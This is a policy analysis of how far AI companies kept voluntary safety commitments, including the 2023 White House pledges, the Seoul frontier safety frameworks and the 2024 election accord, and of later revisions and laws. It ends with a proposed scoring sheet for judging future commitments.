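The US government obtained eight promises from leading AI companies in 2023, but nobody arranged to audit whether the companies kept them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

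In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promise to attack their own systems to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share what they learn about risks, and protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, since anyone who copies them has the model. They also promise to reward outsiders who report faults, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, report what models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer.

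Some of the voluntary commitments are easy to check, such as paying outsiders who report faults in a company's AI systems. Others, such as "advancing privacy" and "protecting children", are too general to check. The July text was also narrow in scope. Where it mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than any already released, so a company could release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without having promised to test it. The September version instead compared new models with each company's own best model.

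The second set of promises came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed commitments announced by the British and South Korean governments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organizations joined later, bringing the total to 20. According to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signers had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Each company had to define in its framework the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and it promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

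### Thirty yes-or-no questions

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight White House promises into 30 questions, using the promises' own wording. They searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave one point for each question the documents answered with a clear yes. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-question pairs, then discussed their disagreements with the rest of the team.

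OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. The average was 54% in the published paper's abstract and 53.3% in its results. The table shows the average for each promise from the longer preprint, where some scores differ slightly from the published ones.

| Promise | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
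| Report capabilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Study risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 50% |
| Red-team models | 3 | 35% |
| Help solve society's problems | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report faults | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% |

The top score, for labelling audio and images, is partly due to the scoring method, which gave full marks to companies whose models produce neither. Among the eight companies whose models do, the published average was 83.9%, still the highest for any commitment.

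Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The published paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The scoring of Palantir can explain the difference. The scorers gave it three automatic passes in its own table because it does not develop frontier models, the most capable kind, but the summary table lists it with zero. Counting those passes raises the average from 16.7% to 22.9%. Neither score is satisfactory, because the commitment does not apply to a company with nothing to protect.

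### Scoring one promise

Anthropic's score for protecting its weights shows how the method works. The evidence comes from the preprint, where Wang and colleagues explain each decision.

| Question | What the company had published | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Does it keep the weights in a secure environment? | A description of security measures for the weights, including controls that need two people | 1 |
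| Does it have a programme to detect threats from insiders? | A security standard that indicates such a programme exists | 1 |
| Does it limit access to staff who need the weights for their work? | A description of tools for managing access, with no specific statement about the weights | 0 |

A score of two points out of three is 67%. Each question also counts for one thirtieth of the company's overall score, and Anthropic passed 24 of the 30 questions.

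Anthropic may well have restricted access to its weights in 2024, but it lost the third point because it had not said so clearly enough. One more sentence in a public document could have raised its score to 100%, and a company with careless security could have earned the point the same way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that firms may have good reasons to keep security arrangements private, and that only the promise about public reporting required them to publish anything.

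### Disclosure and conduct

The scores therefore measure what companies disclosed, and a company can score well while doing the work badly. The preprint gives OpenAI full marks for red-teaming and for rewarding outsiders who report faults. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published in July 2024, cites the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman as saying that OpenAI's reward programme excluded problems with its models. It also cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in a single week.

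The scoring also required considerable judgment. The two researchers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 75.6%. If each had passed about half at random, they would have agreed about half the time. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague promises, and their example from Meta supports this explanation. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms makes some abuse undetectable.

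Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, scored 74.4% on average, compared with 40.7% for the other companies. This does not show that membership makes companies keep their commitments, because the members include the largest AI developers, which have more staff to write reports. Membership also earned companies points on up to two of the 30 questions, both about sharing information. Those points could account for nearly 7 percentage points of the 34-point gap.

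The study also doesn't show what the companies would have done without promising. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, but companies have reason to do that anyway, because it helps them sell their models. To estimate the effect of signing, researchers could score the same companies on documents from before July 2023 and compare their change over time with that of developers that never signed, such as Mistral AI and xAI. This would give a rough estimate, as in the study of Dutch accountants, though the companies that signed may already have been planning to publish more.

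### Promises about the 2024 elections

On 16 February 2024, technology companies announced an agreement at the Munich Security Conference to limit deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) notes that more than 40 countries were due to vote. The 27 signers included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. They made eight commitments, including to detect deceptive content, respond to it and be open with the public about their policies.

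*Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, examined what the accord's signers said they had done. They had three chances to report: a reply to Senator Mark Warner, an update on the accord's website, and a reply to the Brennan Center. About 85% gave the senator some information. Fewer than half used either of the other two chances, and only 12 companies answered the Brennan Center. It sent its request to Amazon on 18 December and asked for a statement before 16 January, so the holidays may have reduced the number of replies.

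Across the three sets of reports, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that the reviewers accepted whatever companies told them. They rated a commitment as met if the company described enough specific actions, partly met if it was vague, and not met if it said nothing.

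Google's work on public education received two ratings under this method. In its website update, the company wrote that it supported media literacy, and the reviewers marked the commitment as partly met. In its letter to Warner, Google described election information panels and a €25 million investment, and the reviewers marked the commitment as met. Google may not have done anything more between the two reports. About two-thirds of the "not met" ratings came from reports that companies never submitted, so those ratings are also weak evidence of what the companies did.

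The review is good evidence that many companies broke their promise to be transparent, because a missing report is a failure to inform the public. It is weak evidence about the other seven commitments. The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed the result of a major election, but nobody knows whether the accord contributed to that. The center recommends that signers of any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits.

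### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul promise is easier to check because it had a deadline and a visible result. In late 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, listed 12 companies with frameworks.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published before 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, OpenAI |
| Published in the run-up to the French summit or as it opened | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft |
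| Published a draft by the summit and a final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Joined after Seoul and published in 2025 | Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on devices) |
| Had published nothing by late 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Nine of the 16 original signers met the deadline with a finished framework. Eight signers in the table lack a proper framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also reports eight, including all three Chinese signers.

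Five companies that had gone months without a framework all published one just before the summit, within days of the date they had agreed to. This is some of the better evidence that a voluntary commitment changed what AI companies did. They might have published eventually without the commitment, and the laws then in preparation gave them another reason to write a framework, but the public deadline seems at least to have affected the timing. Anthropic's framework dates from September 2023, eight months before the Seoul commitment, so the commitment cannot explain it.

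### What the frameworks say

Most frameworks rely on "if-then" commitments. If a test shows that a model has reached a certain level of danger, the company must add certain protections before going further. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Microsoft's framework lets the company deploy models rated low or medium risk under its ordinary rules, but requires further review and protections for those rated high or critical. The main risks these frameworks cover are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act on their own, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

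*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most could improve a great deal using existing practices.

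The Seoul text did not require companies to do everything a nuclear plant does, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its commitment. But the text did require thresholds, and it states that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without a measurement. On risk tolerance, most companies seem to have published the document they promised without the content that would make it useful.

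Many frameworks also let the company decide later what to do. The company "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", and the framework often does not specify who makes the final decision. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the frameworks currently do more to help the companies' own staff plan than to help outsiders hold the companies to account. They scored only the documents, so a company's practice could be better or worse.

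### Google drops its weapons exclusion

Companies can also rewrite a promise. After staff protested its Pentagon drone contract in 2018, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 the company removed the whole list.

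Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, gave the reasons in a company blog post, writing that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that supports national security, among other aims. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Human Rights Watch replied that a leading company was abandoning its own red lines just when the industry needed responsible leadership.

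People who accept the argument about democracies may think Google's new policy is better than the old one, but it is a much weaker promise. Under the 2018 list, an outsider who learned that Google had sold a targeting system could have said that the sale broke the list. Under the new principles, the company could reply that a human approves each strike and that the law permits it. The change did not cancel the separate pledge against autonomous weapons that DeepMind had signed.

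### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, set out the protections models would need at each level of capability. The company committed to pause development if it could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that unilateral commitment.

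Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years, and wanted to reinforce what worked and make its decisions more transparent. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance. The new version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review, and recommendations for the whole industry, as well as an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

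The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely regard this as a broken commitment, and that some of them conclude no AI company's safety promise is worth anything. The blogger also asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

The company's case is stronger than it may sound. Like the chemical company that cleans up alone, a developer that pauses alone may achieve little if its rivals carry on, and it might leave less careful people with the most advanced systems. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, so it was obvious from the start that pausing alone would put it at a disadvantage. The policy was valuable mainly because Anthropic seemed to accept that disadvantage.

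### Is an open revision a breach?

Neither company hid what it had done. The Seoul text even lets companies change their approaches to all eight of its numbered commitments if they publish their reasons. One of the eight is the promise not to deploy a model whose risks are too high. Read literally, the text allows a company to weaken that promise, the strongest made at Seoul, and still comply by publishing its reasons.

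A company that openly explains why it is breaking a promise can still harm people who relied on it. Suppose a friend promises to drive you to the airport on Friday, then writes on Thursday night to say that petrol has become expensive. She has been open and given a reason, but you have lost your lift. If she had written a month earlier, you could have made other plans. Similarly, employees may have joined an AI company, and legislators may have held back from legislating, because the company promised to pause.

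So it makes sense to ask how close the promise was to restricting the company when it changed, and whether the reason for the change was new. A company that discovers its safety test doesn't work should replace it, and doing so breaks no promise worth keeping. But dropping a limit because it has begun to restrict the company is much the same as breaking it, even if the company follows the rules for revision. By this standard, Anthropic's change looks closer to a breach than a correction, since the main reason given was competition. So does Google's, although Google had never promised to keep its list for any particular time.

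Publishing policies still has some value, because outsiders can see when a company weakens or drops a commitment. Anthropic publishes its old policies, with marked-up changes for the versions just before and after 3.0, but it lists no marked-up copy for 3.0 itself, where readers would need one most. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic had reached version 3.4 before the end of 2026, so anyone holding it to a promise must first find out which version applies. Stelling and colleagues found other frameworks that had become weaker without a clear justification.

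### Promises that became law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows exactly what counts as a violation. The European Union's AI Act places duties directly on companies that provide general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

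For a company with annual sales of $20 billion, the maximum fine in California is $1 million for each violation. The European maximum is $600 million.

The table compares the earlier promises with the main duties in the two laws. The European duties to test models, secure them and report incidents apply only to the most powerful models.

| Earlier promise | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
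| Publish a safety framework | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Companies that sign the Act's Code of Practice must give one to the EU's AI Office |
| Report capabilities and limits | Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model | Providers must document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them |
| Red-team models | Large developers must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk | Providers must test their models, including by attacking them |
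| Share information about risks with governments | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state | Providers must report serious incidents |
| Protect model weights | The framework must describe how the company secures them | Providers must have adequate cybersecurity |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | No duty | Providers must mark them so that software can detect it |
| Reward outsiders who report faults | No duty | No duty |
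| Stop if risks stay above the company's threshold | Only if the company's framework says so | Providers must reduce serious risks, but the Act names no threshold for stopping |

The change matters most where companies had done least. In the study by Wang and colleagues, only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. GovAI credits company frameworks with helping lay the foundation for both laws and for New York's RAISE Act. The voluntary promises were probably useful as a first draft of the legal rules, and supporters of the student privacy pledge made a similar claim about their pledge.

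Laws based on the voluntary commitments also kept some of their weaknesses. California's SB 53 holds each company to a framework that the company writes itself, so a precise framework creates more ways to be fined than a vague one. Writing "we will pause" is legally riskier than writing "we may consider pausing." A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU's AI Act avoids part of this problem by setting the duties itself. Signing its Code of Practice is optional, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the Act.

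The White House commitments were to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. The text doesn't specify who decides when that has happened, or whether a law in California or Europe counts. A company could now argue that some of its 2023 promises have expired, including ones that no American law has replaced.

### A scoring sheet for the next commitment

Scoring one promised act at a time is better than using company-wide averages, which hide too much. This sheet assigns points to the earlier questions about company pledges. The first four rows concern the pledge's text, so a reader can fill them in on the day of the announcement. The last two concern the company's conduct and can only be filled in later. Promises that have nothing to do with a company's business are left out and receive no points.

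| Question | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would two outsiders agree on whether the company kept it? | Rarely | On some parts | Nearly always |
| When must the company act? | It doesn't say | At once or "soon", with no date for finishing | By a stated date |
| What happens if it fails? | Nothing set out in advance | It loses a membership or a badge | It pays a penalty |
| How can it change the promise? | However it likes | By publishing its reasons | Only after a long notice period |
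| What shows that it acted? | Nothing, or a general assurance | Its own detailed account | Something outsiders have inspected |
| Did signing change anything? | It acted no differently, or nobody knows | It acted after signing, but nobody compared it with non-signers | It changed more than similar companies that did not sign |

Here is how three cases score, using the evidence above.

| Promise | Text (out of 8) | Company | Conduct (out of 4) |
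|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | 4 | Microsoft | 3 |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | 4 | Mistral AI, as of late 2025 | 0 |
| Protect model weights (White House) | 2 | Anthropic, as of 2024 | 1 |

The Seoul promise gets two points for setting a deadline and one for requiring companies to publish their reasons for any changes. It gets one more because outsiders can agree on whether a framework exists, though not on whether it is good enough. It gets none for penalties, though SB 53 would now add two points for a large developer in California. Microsoft gets two points for publishing a document that anyone can inspect and one for doing so close to the deadline. Anthropic gets one point for describing its security but none for change, because nobody has compared how it protected its model weights before and after it signed.

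Other readers may score some of these differently. If they disagree by more than a point or two, the promise is probably too vague to be worth much. The last row is the hardest to fill in later, because companies move and delete old pages. Anyone who plans to judge a new commitment should save the policies of the companies that sign it, and of a few rivals that don't, on the day of the signing.
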